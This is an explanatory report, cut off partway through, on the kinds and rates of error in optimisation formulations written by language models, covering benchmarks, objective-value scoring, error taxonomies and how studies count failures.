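# Kinds and rates of error in optimisation models written by language models

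## What the benchmarks ask for and how an answer goes wrong

Optimisation modelling turns a decision problem stated in words into mathematics that a computer can solve. For example, a factory planning its week and a power company choosing which plants to run both need to find the best choice within their limits. Programs called solvers do this well, but they accept only mathematics, and writing the mathematics takes training. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of users of Gurobi, a commercial solver, in which 81% held advanced degrees.

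Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could lower that barrier, since they can read the description and write the mathematics themselves. Researchers have built a dozen or so test sets to measure this ability, but most papers report only the percentage of problems answered correctly, which doesn't show what went wrong in the rest. The language model may have left out a limit, copied a figure wrongly, chosen the wrong quantities to decide on, or set the wrong goal. The kind of error matters to anyone who has to check the result, because proofreading what is written will not reveal what was left out.

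### The parts of a formulation

Take a workshop that makes tables and chairs. Each table earns 50 and uses 4 units of wood and 2 hours of labour. Each chair earns 30 and uses 3 units of wood and 1 hour. The workshop has 120 units of wood and 50 hours of labour, and it can sell at most 40 chairs. With x for the number of tables and y for the number of chairs, the problem becomes:

- maximise 50x + 30y
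- wood: 4x + 3y ≤ 120
- labour: 2x + y ≤ 50
- demand: y ≤ 40
- x and y are whole numbers, and neither is negative

This mathematical model is called a formulation. Its decision variables, x and y, are the quantities to choose. Its objective, 50x + 30y, is the quantity to maximise, or in other problems to minimise. The constraints are the conditions that a plan must meet, and the parameters are the given numbers, such as the profits, the 4 and the 3 in the wood constraint, and the 120 units of wood in stock. A plan that meets every constraint is feasible. The best feasible plan here is 15 tables and 20 chairs, which uses all the wood and labour and earns 1350, the optimal value.

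The general form in textbooks is to choose x to minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0, where x stands for all the variables together, f is the objective, and g and h are the inequality and equality constraints. The workshop problem takes this form if we minimise the negative of the profit and write the wood constraint as 4x + 3y − 120 ≤ 0.

The type of program depends on its functions and variables. Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues give the usual definitions in *Enhancing Decision Making Through the Integration of Large Language Models*. In a linear program, every function is linear, meaning that it adds up variables each multiplied by a fixed number, and the variables may take fractional values. If some or all of the variables must be whole numbers, the program is mixed-integer, though people usually call it an "integer program" when all of them must be. The workshop problem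 is an integer program. It would become nonlinear if, for example, each extra chair lowered the price of all the others, because the revenue from chairs would then contain y multiplied by itself.

Some problem descriptions leave out constraints, such as the fact that the workshop cannot sell half a table. Xiao and colleagues give a harder example, in which a power company decides hour by hour which plants to switch on. A binary variable u, which can only be 0 or 1, records whether a plant is on, and another, y, records whether it has just started, because each start costs money. To link them, the formulation needs a constraint that y in any hour must be at least u in that hour minus u in the hour before. The description does not state this constraint explicitly. Without it, a solver that is minimising cost will set every y to 0, and the total will leave out the cost of starting the plants.

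The same printed example contains a different kind of error. The description requires spare capacity from the selected plants, but the reserve constraint adds up maximum output minus actual output over all plants, so a plant that is switched off counts as reserve. This is an incorrect constraint, whereas the missing start-up link is a constraint omission. A variable error is a decision variable that is missing, unnecessary, wrongly defined or of the wrong type. A sound formulation can still fail through an implementation error, when the solver code does not match the mathematics.

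### The datasets

NL4Opt, short for Natural Language for Optimization, began as a competition at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,101 linear-programming word problems, split into 713 for training, 99 for development and 289 for testing. Twenty engineers and operations researchers spent three months on the first 600. A program suggested annotations for the other 501, and at least two experts checked each problem. Sales, advertising and investment problems appear in all three sets, but production, transport and science problems appear only in the development and test sets, so these sets include subjects that are absent from the training data. The organisers concede that the problems are simpler than real ones.

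*LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAMO, a benchmark of 1,209 questions, of which 346 concern differential equations and fall outside optimisation. The rest are divided into EasyLP, with 652 problems at high-school level, and ComplexLP, with 211 at undergraduate level. Despite their names, both sets contain mixed-integer programs. Some questions come from textbooks. For others, the team generated a mathematical structure with random parameters, computed the answer, and had GPT-4 write a real-life scenario around it. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered 87.27% of EasyLP correctly but only 22.75% of ComplexLP.

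IndustryOR was released with ORLM, a language model trained for optimisation modelling. It has 100 problems from industrial practice, in five categories and at three levels of difficulty. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) counts 13 industries, but *ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts eight. *ORThought* also set aside 17 problems that lacked necessary information and sorted the remaining 83 into 18 linear, 47 integer, 14 mixed-integer and 4 nonlinear programs.

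Two unrelated datasets are named OptiBench, so this report calls them OptiBench (ReSocratic) and OptiBench (equivalence). Zhicheng Yang and colleagues published the first with ReSocratic, a method for producing synthetic training data. It has 605 problems with their numerical data in the text, and *OptSkills* (2026) describes a mixture of linear problems, nonlinear problems and problems with tables. Zhuohan Wang and colleagues built the second, which has 816 problems. They started from a type of mathematical program, a problem class such as the knapsack problem and a setting such as cargo loading. A language model then wrote solver code, followed by a description in words. This dataset keeps the numerical data separate from the description, and a program scores answers by testing whether two formulations are equivalent.

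Xiao and colleagues compared the size of the problems in most of these sets. They had a language model formulate each problem, then counted the variables and constraints in the result.

| Dataset | Test problems | Kinds of program | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | linear | 5.59 |
| MAMO EasyLP | 652 | linear, mixed-integer | 7.12 |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 211 | linear, mixed-integer | 13.35 |
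| IndustryOR | 100 | linear, integer, mixed-integer, nonlinear | 14.06 |
| OptiBench (ReSocratic) | 605 | linear, nonlinear | 7.45 |
| OptiBench (equivalence) | 816 | various, numbers kept separate | not measured |

The workshop problem, with two variables and three constraints, is about the size of a typical NL4Opt problem. The sizes are rough and probably too low for the hard sets, because a problem looks smaller when a language model leaves out constraints.

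Four smaller or newer sets turn up in the error studies:

- ComplexOR, from the makers of the multi-agent system Chain-of-Experts, has 37 problems in Xiao and colleagues' count, though Yang and colleagues found only 18 in its public repository.
- NLP4LP has 269 problems and accompanied OptiMUS, another multi-agent system.
- OptMATH-Bench, according to *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), answers the complaint that older sets are too easy and too often linear.
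- LogiOR, by Yang and colleagues, has 92 logistics problems, each with a full formulation, working code and an optimal value that a solver has verified.

Dataset sizes also vary between studies. The reference answers contain mistakes, so later studies drop or repair problems, and they do not all drop the same ones. ComplexLP originally had 211 problems, but it has 203 in *Beyond Verified Answers* and 111 in *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), which also cuts NL4Opt to 213 and EasyLP to 545. Two error rates reported for ComplexLP may therefore come from rather different sets of problems.

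### Scoring by the optimal value

Almost all of these benchmarks score answers by objective-value match. The language model writes a formulation as solver code, the solver runs it, and the answer passes if the optimal value equals the reference value (1350 for the workshop), with no comparison of the constraints.

Comparing optimal values makes sense because one problem has many correct formulations. A labour constraint can be written as 2x + y ≤ 50, as y ≤ 50 − 2x or as 4x + 2y ≤ 100. A line-by-line comparison would need to match all three, but they lead to the same optimal value. Huang and colleagues make this case for MAMO and allow a small tolerance for rounding. An answer passes if it differs from the reference by less than one part in 10,000. It also passes if the difference is below 0.01, or below one unit in the reference's last decimal place where that is smaller. For the workshop,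 any answer within 0.135 of 1350 passes. The tolerance hardly matters in practice. When they widened the second allowance up to ninefold, GPT-4o's scores on EasyLP and ComplexLP did not change, because its wrong answers were off by more than rounding.

NL4Opt originally used a different rule. Ramamonjison and colleagues compared formulations piece by piece, each piece being the objective or one constraint, and counted one error for every unmatched piece in either the reference or the submission. The workshop problem has four pieces, its objective and three limits. An answer that omits the labour constraint leaves one reference piece unmatched and scores three out of four. An answer that gives the labour constraint a wrong coefficient leaves both the reference version and its own version unmatched, so it scores two out of four. This rule therefore penalises an incorrect constraint twice as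 much as a missing one. Under objective-value match, an answer with either error fails if the error changes the optimal value and passes otherwise.

### One mistake at a time

It is realistic to study mistakes one at a time, because a failed formulation is usually mostly right. In *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the faulty variables, constraints and objectives in 100 wrong answers from another model, the small open Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On average, about a third of the components were marked wrong, though this figure depends on the marking model's judgement.

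The table makes one change at a time to the workshop's formulation, except in the fourth row, which makes two.

| Mistake | Plan the solver returns | Optimal value | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit labour | 30 tables, 0 chairs | 1500 | no |
| Omit wood | 5 tables, 40 chairs | 1450 | no |
| Omit y ≤ 40 | 15 tables, 20 chairs | 1350 | yes |
| Omit wood and labour | none | unbounded | no |
| Read the wood coefficient 4 as 3 | 10 tables, 30 chairs | 1400 | no |
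| Minimise instead of maximise | 0 tables, 0 chairs | 0 | no |
| Declare x and y continuous | 15 tables, 20 chairs | 1350 | yes |

Only leaving out both the wood and labour constraints stops the solver from returning a value. Profit can then grow without limit, so the solver reports that the problem is unbounded, and even a user who knows no mathematics learns that something is wrong. Minimising profit instead of maximising it is nearly as easy to catch, because users would question a recommendation to make no tables and earn nothing.

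The answers 1500, 1450 and 1400 are more troublesome. Each comes with a plan that looks sensible but needs more labour or wood than the workshop has: 30 tables need 60 hours of labour, 5 tables and 40 chairs need 140 units of wood, and 10 tables and 30 chairs need 130. These are silent errors, mistakes in a model that still runs and returns a plausible answer. The benchmark can detect them because it includes the correct answer, 1350, but the workshop's owner does not have that answer. Wasserkrug and colleagues worry about this situation and point out that decision-makers without training in optimisation cannot be expected to check the model themselves.

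The benchmark also fails to detect two mistakes. Omitting y ≤ 40 or declaring the variables continuous leaves the optimal value at 1350, so the scoring rule marks the answer correct. Counting errors only in failed answers misses both.

A wrong value also doesn't identify the mistake behind it. A model can give 1450 because it omits the wood constraint, because it reverses the constraint's sign to 4x + 3y ≥ 120, or because it misreads the profit on a chair as 35 with every constraint intact. These are an omission, an incorrect constraint and a wrong parameter in the objective, but all three count as the same failure under the scoring rule. The misread profit even leaves the plan correct, at 15 tables and 20 chairs. To learn how often each kind of mistake occurs, a person or program has to read the formulation.

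The distance from the reference value is not a much better guide. Liu and colleagues train a language model partly on this distance because they hypothesise that larger modelling errors tend to produce larger deviations. Under their formula, the workshop model scores 0.9 out of 1 for closeness if it lacks the labour constraint, and 0 if it has every constraint but "minimise" in place of "maximise". One example cannot refute a hypothesis about averages, but this one shows that it is hard to tell from the size of a deviation which mistake, or how many, caused it.

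Unboundedness is one of several ways an answer can fail to produce a value. Another is code that breaks the rules of its format. Huang and colleagues asked for files in a strict format that requires variables on the left of each inequality, so y ≤ 50 − 2x would fail even though it is correct. They let each language model repair such errors without changing the mathematics. After GPT-4o's repairs, about 98% of its optimisation files ran, leaving some 18 of 863 that did not. About 145 of its 211 answers on ComplexLP, the harder set, were still wrong, so most failures there came from files that the solver could read.

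A formulation can also be infeasible, with constraints that contradict one another so that no plan satisfies them all. Huang and colleagues print an example, a tour of four cities, without noting that it is infeasible. As printed, the constraints force the tour to use both the link from city 1 to city 2 and the link from city 1 to city 3, while another constraint allows only one link out of city 1, so no solver could return a tour. The paper uses the example to illustrate the wrong type of decision variable, which it calls one of the most common modelling errors, because the language model declared the variables as integers when they should have been binary. But the file also limits each variable to the range from 0 to 1, and an integer in that range is already binary. The label "variable error" therefore does not explain this failure, and every tally of error types relies on labels like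 it.

### Why some omissions show and others do not

Omitting a constraint leaves every feasible plan feasible and may allow others. If that is the only error, a feasible problem therefore cannot become infeasible, and the optimal value either stays the same or improves (rises when maximising, falls when minimising). Which outcome occurs depends on the other constraints.

If the remaining constraints let profit increase without limit, the problem becomes unbounded. In the table example, this happens only when the wood and labour constraints are both missing, because each limits the number of tables. If the remaining constraints still limit profit but allow a higher maximum, the optimal plan and its value change, as they do when only the wood or only the labour constraint is missing. If an optimal plan for the reduced problem also satisfies the missing constraint, the optimal value stays the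 same.

The limit on chairs belongs to the last group because the wood constraint already implies it. That constraint means 3y is at most 120, so y cannot exceed 40, and omitting the limit does no harm with these numbers. With 150 units of wood, however, the correct formulation yields 1450, from 5 tables and 40 chairs, while the defective one yields 1500, from 50 chairs, which is 10 more than the workshop can sell. Because new data can expose the omission in this way, it matters most for sets such as ComplexOR, NLP4LP and OptiBench (equivalence), which keep the numbers apart from the description. Xiao and colleagues note that industry prefers formulations of this sort because it can reuse them with new data.

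The continuous variables also pass by accident, because the workshop's best plan happens to consist of whole numbers even when fractions are allowed. With 51 hours of labour instead of 50, the continuous version recommends 16.5 tables and 18 chairs, with an objective value of 1365, while the best whole-number plan is 17 of each, with a value of 1360. The continuous version's answer would then fall outside MAMO's tolerance.

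That variant also shows that leaving out a constraint isn't always harmless when some of the supply it limits is unused. In a linear program, removing a constraint that has slack at the optimum doesn't change the optimal value, but it can when the variables must be whole numbers. The optimal plan of 17 tables and 17 chairs leaves one unit of wood unused, yet removing the wood constraint raises the optimal value from 1360 to 1470.

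Huang and colleagues judge the risk of a faulty formulation passing to be low. From the spread of answers in their dataset, they calculate that a guess would land within 0.01 of the right value for about 7.3% of the linear-programming questions. That figure applies to random numbers, and the rate for real mistakes could be well above or below it. A faulty formulation usually shares most of its constraints with the correct one, and it returns exactly the right value if the faulty part does not affect the optimum. For example, their own illustration of how a small change alters the answer includes the constraint x + y ≤ 20 alongside the limits x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 5, which already keep the sum at 15 or below. A language model could omit x + y ≤ 20 every time and still be marked correct.

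Software built around language models has the same limitation. The system that Yang and colleagues propose runs the code it has generated and repairs it when execution fails. If the code runs but the formulation is wrong, the system does not try to revise it, and they call detecting such errors an open challenge. None of the seven changes in the table would make the code crash.

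## How the studies define and count errors

Errors have to be classified by reading the formulation, because neither the optimal value nor a clean run identifies a mistake. The studies use different error categories, calculate error rates from different totals, and allow different numbers of labels per answer. Some have experts assign the labels, and others use language models. The choice of total alone can give the same set of answers an omission rate of 2% or 40%.

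### The category schemes

The 2024 OptiMUS paper, by AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, names three causes of failure: missing or wrong constraints, incorrect modelling, and coding errors. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), which reuses the scheme, illustrates incorrect modelling with the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of cities. In its example, the language model defines a binary variable for each city when the formulation needs one for each link between two cities. The scheme has no separate category for errors in the objective. Minimising profit instead of maximising it would presumably count as incorrect modelling, since it is neither a faulty constraint nor a bug in the code.

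Because the scheme counts missing and wrong constraints together, it cannot show how often language models leave constraints out. Later papers shorten the label, which makes this easy to overlook. *OptiTree* (2025) has a row for "missing constraints", but its example is a rota in which people work eight-hour shifts, so those who start at 8 pm are still on duty between 1 and 2 am. If the language model leaves them out of the sum for that hour, the constraint is present but incorrect, so the row probably contains both kinds of error. *Opt-Verifier* also has a row for "missing constraints", next to one for failed debugging. Existing systems start debugging only when the code raises an error, so an answer that lacks a constraint but still runs could belong in either row.

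Yang and colleagues classify each error by what is wrong and which element is affected. An element can be incorrect (the language model included a needed element but formulated it badly), missing or spurious. The affected element can be the variables, objective, constraints, parameters or code, which gives 15 combinations. For the objective, "missing" and "spurious" refer to single terms, such as a cost that the language model failed to subtract.

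Liu and colleagues use 16 categories of error, with four for variables, five for the objective, five for constraints and two for parameters. The constraint categories are omitted constraints, incorrect constraints, superfluous constraints, confusion between equalities and inequalities, and "incorrect or missing advanced modeling techniques". The last of these overlaps with omission. If a language model never writes the constraint that expresses an if-then rule, an annotator could choose either label. None of the 16 categories covers errors in code.

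The most detailed scheme is by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, a system that audits finished formulations. Their operations-research experts defined 83 types of error: 18 for the objective, 18 for variables, 31 for constraints and 16 for implementation. An answer's formulation must be faithful to the description, and its code must be faithful to the formulation. A limit missing from the formulation is a constraint error, but a limit that is in the formulation and missing from the code is an implementation error, even though the solver receives the same defective problem either way. A count of constraint errors under this scheme therefore leaves out omissions that occur only in the code.

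To test their system, Li and colleagues inserted single errors into correct answers to 484 benchmark problems. They could construct at least one clean case for only 58 of the 83 error types. The other 25 may well occur in practice, but none of these problems had a suitable place to insert them.

Some schemes sort errors by stage of the work or by class of problem. SemOPT separates errors of strategy from errors in the mathematical model and in the code, while OptiMind collects common errors by problem class. *MM-OptBench* (2026), whose problems come partly as images, separates misreading the input from "structural modeling" errors, which include missing constraints, continuous variables that should be integer, and a wrong objective. *FrontierOR* (2026) covers large problems for which the language model also designs the solution method, so its five categories include failures of heuristic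 search. *OR-License* (2026) tests language models on whole consulting-style projects and splits constraint errors into dynamic and static, depending on whether they involve change over time. A missing stock balance (this month's stock equals last month's, plus production, minus sales) would probably count as dynamic, and a missing labour limit as static.

| Scheme | Categories | Omissions separate from incorrect constraints? |
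|---|---|---|
| OptiMUS | missing or wrong constraints; incorrect modelling; coding errors | no |
| Yang and colleagues | incorrect, missing or spurious, for each of five elements | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 16, under variables, objective, constraints and parameters | yes, with some overlap |
| Li and colleagues | 83 types in four families | in the types, but not in the families |
| SemOPT | strategy; mathematical model; code | no |
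| OptiMind | common errors for each problem class | depends on the class |
| *MM-OptBench* | misreading; structural modelling; solution procedure | no |
| *FrontierOR* | five, including constraint specification | no |
| *OR-License* | static constraints; dynamics; objective; uncertainty; implementation | no |

### Three mistakes under six schemes

We can extend the workshop example from the previous section to show how much the schemes differ. Suppose the workshop must rent a lathe for 120 to make chairs. The formulation then needs a binary variable z for renting the lathe, an objective of 50x + 30y − 120z, and the constraint y ≤ 40z, which forces z to be 1 if the workshop makes any chairs. Because of the rent, the best plan is 25 tables and no chairs, for a profit of 1250. A language model that omits z will recommend 15 tables and 20 chairs and report a profit of 1350, but the workshop would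 earn only 1230 after paying the rent.

Suppose the language model makes one of three mistakes: it drops the labour limit, writes 3 instead of 4 as the wood needed per table, or leaves out z and everything that depends on it. No study has classified these exact mistakes, so the classifications in the table come from applying each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Labour limit dropped | Wood coefficient 3 instead of 4 | z and its constraint left out |
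|---|---|---|---|
| OptiMUS | missing or wrong constraints | missing or wrong constraints | incorrect modelling, or missing or wrong constraints |
| Yang and colleagues | missing constraint | incorrect parameter or incorrect constraint | missing variable, missing constraint and missing objective term |
| Liu and colleagues | constraint omission | incorrect constraint, or either parameter category | one label out of four candidates |
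| Li and colleagues | constraint family | constraint family | variable, constraint and objective families |
| SemOPT | mathematical model | mathematical model | strategy or mathematical model |
| OptiMind | under the problem's class | under the problem's class | under the problem's class |

The dropped limit causes little trouble. Where a scheme has a label for omissions, this mistake gets it.

The wrong coefficient is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues have one category for parameters with wrong values and another for correct parameters that the language model uses wrongly. The language model may have recorded the wood needed for a chair and for a table correctly, then used the chair's 3 units for the table. An annotator who looks at the constraint instead of the number could just as well choose "incorrect constraint". If the wrong number is in the objective, such as a profit of 35 per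 chair, the choice is between a parameter error and an objective error. Li and colleagues have no separate family for parameters. They list "coefficient misbinding" under the objective, and their closest types for constraints are "constraint too weak" and "misuse of threshold or boundary parameters". *MM-OptBench* classifies a coefficient that the language model misreads from an image as a reading error. Given the same answers, a scheme with a class for parameter or reading errors will therefore tend to count fewer constraint errors than a scheme without one.

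Omitting z is a single mistake, but it removes a variable, a constraint and a term of the objective. Yang and colleagues would count this as three errors. Liu and colleagues would count it as one, which their annotators would have to label as either an omitted variable, an omitted constraint, an omitted objective term or a missing advanced technique.

A language model may include z and its cost but omit the constraint y ≤ 40z. The solver then leaves the cost out of the total, as with the missing start-up link in the power-plant example. Li and colleagues classify this as a variable error, "missing coupling between master and auxiliary variables", although most people would call it a constraint omission. Their example is a closed warehouse that still ships goods. They reserve the constraint family for cases where a core structural constraint is missing, so they count some omitted constraints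 as variable errors.

### Four denominators

In an invented example, a language model answers 100 problems. Experts judge 20 of the answers wrong and find 30 errors in them. Nine of the errors are constraint omissions, which occur in eight answers. The 100 problems require 500 constraints in total. A stronger model gets five of the same problems wrong and makes six errors, including three constraint omissions, each in a different answer.

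| Omissions as a share of | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| all answers | 8 of 100 = 8% | 3 of 100 = 3% |
| wrong answers | 8 of 20 = 40% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| all errors | 9 of 30 = 30% | 3 of 6 = 50% |
| required constraints | 9 of 500 = 1.8% | 3 of 500 = 0.6% |

The percentages are all correct, but they have different uses. The share of all answers that lack a constraint shows how often to expect that error. The share of wrong answers that lack one, or the share of errors that are missing constraints, helps in deciding which kind of error to work on next. The share of required constraints that are missing makes problems of different sizes easier to compare, since a problem with 50 constraints offers more chances to forget one than a problem with three.

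Error composition is the share of errors that falls under each kind, whatever the total number. A kind's share can rise as its rate falls, so one model may leave out fewer constraints than another even though omissions make up more of its failures. *OptiTree* scales its failure rates to sum to 1, which leaves only the composition. *FrontierOR* divides the count of each kind by the number of error labels. *OR-License* divides by the number of "error events" and warns that the resulting shares do not break down a model's probability of failure. For example, static constraint errors make up 42.7% of the error events of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, but this figure does not show how many of its projects fail because of such errors.

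Studies also need to define "wrong answers". In the invented case, experts read all 100 answers and find omissions in eight of the first model's 20 wrong answers, or 40%. Suppose instead that the researchers inspect only the answers that fail objective-value match, and that five of the 20 wrong answers happen to return the right value. If four of those five lack a constraint, the researchers will find omissions in four of the remaining 15, or 27%.

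The error ratio of Liu and colleagues, which averaged about a third, belongs to none of these four. It divides the number of wrong or missing components in one answer by the number of components in the correct formulation, counting variables, constraints and the objective. The workshop with the lathe has eight components: three variables, one objective, and constraints for wood, labour, demand and the lathe. Forgetting z makes three of them wrong or missing, so the ratio is 0.375. A ratio near a third can therefore come from one mistake or from several independent ones. The ratio also leaves out superfluous constraints, because both counts include only components of the correct formulation.

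### One label or several

Liu and colleagues sorted errors into 16 categories, using samples of 300 wrong answers from a model before specialised training and 300 from the same model afterwards. Three experts independently chose the dominant error in each answer. The paper describes their agreement as high but gives no figure. Some answers seem to be missing from the count, because the printed percentages fit totals of 297 and 283 rather than 300. For example, one category has 4.4% of the first sample, which would be 13.2 answers out of 300.

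With one label per answer, the shares add up to 100% and are easy to compare, but lesser errors are not counted. An answer that omits the labour limit and also minimises profit would probably count only as an objective error. Constraint omission was the dominant error in 10.1% of the first sample, so the proportion of those answers with any omission could be considerably higher. Because the shares must add up to 100%, if training removes errors in the objective, the shares of the remaining categories rise even if those errors are no more frequent than before.

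Yang and colleagues count every error they find in a failed answer, so an answer with many errors adds more to the total than an answer with one. In Li and colleagues' review of 6,292 answers, experts could mark any combination of the four error families, but each family only once per answer, so an answer that lacks three constraints gets the same constraint label as one that lacks one. The labels can still outnumber the faulty answers, as with the small model Qwen3-4b, which received 544 labels for 419 faulty answers.

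The experts also followed a rule against double counting. If the formulation omits the labour limit and the code omits it too, the answer gets a constraint label but no implementation label. Without this rule, almost every modelling error would count twice, because code normally repeats the formulation's errors.

Li and colleagues labelled these answers only by family, although they had 83 types available. Labelling exact types would have cost far more, and the experts would have had trouble applying them consistently, because neighbouring types are hard to tell apart and several errors in one answer interact. As a result, a constraint label on a real answer can mean a missing limit, a reversed inequality or a wrong coefficient. The largest expert review therefore doesn't separate omissions from other errors, a defect it shares with the OptiMUS scheme.

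### Experts and language-model judges

A language model can label thousands of answers cheaply. Liu and colleagues used one as the judge for their error ratio. They gave it the problem, a correct formulation and the code being checked, and told it to consider only the logic of each component.

The tests of *OptArgus* show how often such judgements can be wrong. Li and colleagues compared it with a simpler detector, a language model given a single prompt to find errors. The simpler detector reported at least one error in 51.7% of 484 answers that experts had certified as correct. At that rate, it would raise about 41 false alarms on the 80 correct answers of the first invented model, about twice the number of that model's answers that contain an error. *OptArgus*, which divides the work among several specialised prompts, raised false alarms on 14.7% of the 484 answers.

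Both detectors found planted errors more reliably than they classified them. The single prompt's first diagnosis gave the right family in 72.3% of the 1,266 cases and the right type in 33.9%. For *OptArgus*, the figures were 76.7% and 40.3%. A language model's counts of errors by family may therefore be usable, but its counts by narrower type are unreliable.

The results also depend on which language model does the judging and on its instructions. When the team replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-Max-Preview, the single prompt's false-alarm rate fell from 51.7% to 39.7%, while that of *OptArgus* rose from 14.7% to 27.3%. When they instead removed the detailed guidance from the specialised prompts, the F1 score for detecting objective errors in real answers fell from 0.541 to 0.020, so the wording of a prompt can almost remove a whole category of error from the count. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and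 is higher when a method finds more of the real errors and raises fewer false alarms.

Liu and colleagues' judge had an easier task than the detectors because it could consult a correct formulation and they could not. But a judge with a reference may mistake any departure from it for an error.

### Equivalent formulations

Suppose a language model introduces w for the unused hours of labour and writes the labour limit as 2x + y + w = 50, with w ≥ 0. This allows the same numbers of tables and chairs as 2x + y ≤ 50, and many textbooks write it this way. But compared line by line with the reference formulation, the answer has an extra variable and an equality in place of an inequality. Liu and colleagues have an error category for each difference, so a careless annotator could record two errors in a correct answer.

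False errors of this kind would affect some models more than others. Specialised training may teach a model to write formulations like the reference ones, which would lower its error count even if its mathematics had not improved. A capable general model that writes its formulations differently would look worse than it is.

Li and colleagues state the sensible rule that equivalent reformulations are not errors, but their taxonomy does not always follow it. It includes "unnecessary redundant variables" and "failure to exploit sparsity", which can make a formulation clumsy or slow without changing what it means. It also includes a "Big-M" constant (the large number in a linking constraint, such as the 40 in y ≤ 40z) that is too loose. Replacing that 40 with 1000 doesn't change which plans are permitted as long as the demand limit y ≤ 40 is also present, though it can make the model harder to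 solve. If the experts counted such cases in their review, some of the answers they labelled as errors were only inelegant.

In other cases the description allows two formulations that are not equivalent. Several benchmarks leave open whether a quantity must be a whole number, so Liu and colleagues accept an answer on them if either the integer or the continuous version gives the reference value. But in a MAMO ComplexLP problem about the cheapest mix of steak, tofu and four other foods, they count whole-number variables as an error because the text does not ask for whole units. An annotator who assumes steaks are bought whole would record no variable error.

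The hardest case for counting omissions is a constraint that the others already imply, such as the original workshop's limit of 40 chairs. With the original numbers, the formulations with and without it are equivalent, so by a strict comparison nothing is missing, but they differ once there is more wood. Li and colleagues count a missing constraint as an error even when it does not affect the optimum, which makes sense if a formulation has to remain correct when the data change. An automatic check that uses only the printed numbers may accept a formulation without the constraint, and a study that relies on such a check will report fewer omissions.

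## Failed answers sorted into three broad causes

Three papers sort failures into the OptiMUS causes, which are missing or wrong constraints, incorrect modelling, and coding errors. The constraint category makes up from 12.6% to 82.6% of the failures. Some of these percentages rest on only two or three answers, and the category also includes constraints that are present but wrong, so the high figures do not prove that language models mostly go wrong by leaving constraints out.

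The oldest figures come from *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024). Its system divides the work among several agents, each a language model prompted for one job. The system first turns the description into a list of parameters, constraints and an objective. One agent then writes the mathematics for each item, another writes the solver code, and another runs the code and reports crashes.

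The table compares their results with those of the two later papers. None of the three papers gives the number of failures sorted, so the counts are calculated from the accuracies.

| Paper | Dataset | Language model | Failures | Incorrect modelling | Missing or wrong constraints | Coding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues | NL4Opt | GPT-4 | about 61, if they ran the 289 test problems | 43.0% | 36.0% | 21.0% |
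| AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues | ComplexOR | GPT-4 | 7 of 21 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 24.9% |
| AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues | NLP4LP | GPT-4 | 19 of 67 | 53.8% | 15.4% | 30.8% |
| *OptiTree* | ComplexOR | not stated | 3 of 19 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *OptiTree* | IndustryOR | not stated, probably DeepSeek-V3 | 46 of 100 | 10.9% | 82.6% | 6.5% |
| *OptiTree* | OptMATH-Bench | not stated | 79 of 166, if DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% | 61.9% | 14.3% |
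| *Opt-Verifier* | NL4Opt | not stated | unknown | not given | 37.3% | not given |
| *Opt-Verifier* | MAMO ComplexLP | not stated | unknown | not given | 20.0% | not given |

### The OptiMUS figures and their citations

Later papers cite different figures from OptiMUS because they report different causes of failure. *Opt-Verifier* cites the constraint shares, which are 36.0% for NL4Opt and 12.6% for ComplexOR, whereas *OptiTree* cites the share of incorrect modelling for ComplexOR, which is 62.5%. All three numbers are correct. The preprint that AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues posted in February 2024 has the same table as the conference version, so the difference does not come from a revision.

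*Opt-Verifier* wrongly presents 36.0% and 12.6% as the prevalence of errors in constraints and variable definitions in NL4Opt and ComplexOR, respectively. These are shares of OptiMUS's failures, and OptiMUS fails on only 21.2% of NL4Opt and a third of ComplexOR, so constraint failures make up about 7.6% and 4.2% of all answers. The two figures also leave out incorrect modelling, the category that includes wrong variable definitions. Adding it would raise the shares of failures to 79.0% and 75.1%.

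The ComplexOR column also rests on very few answers. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues gathered 21 of the dataset's 37 problems, filling in missing data with invented numbers, and OptiMUS solved 14. That leaves seven failures, but 62.5% of seven is not a whole number. The printed shares fit five, one and two failures out of eight, though two of the shares are off by a tenth of a point. So the 12.6% that a later paper cites as evidence of a widespread problem is probably one answer. NLP4LP had 67 problems at the time, and the accuracy on it implies 19 failures, but the shares fit seven, two and four out of 13. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues may have sorted failures from a different run, or only some from this one.

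Most of these failures were crashes rather than silent errors. The conference version adds a table of how many programs ran, and on ComplexOR five of the 21 did not. If both tables describe the same runs, programs that never ran account for about 70% of the failures on NL4Opt and ComplexOR, and nearly 90% on NLP4LP. Yet only 21% to 31% of failures are classed as coding errors, so a faulty formulation must have been recorded as the cause of many crashes.

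That pattern is out of date. *OptiTree* reran OptiMUS with the later GPT-4o, and every NL4Opt program ran without an error. Of the answers, 82.0% were correct, so all the failures were wrong answers rather than crashes.

### OptiTree

OptiTree is a system that finds standard problem types similar to a given problem, such as inventory problems, and gives the language model notes on how to formulate them. It was tested with GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, but the failure table in *OptiTree* names neither. The failures in the IndustryOR column are very likely DeepSeek-V3's, because the shares for the three causes exactly match 5, 38 and 3 of its 46 failures and don't fit GPT-4o's 52.

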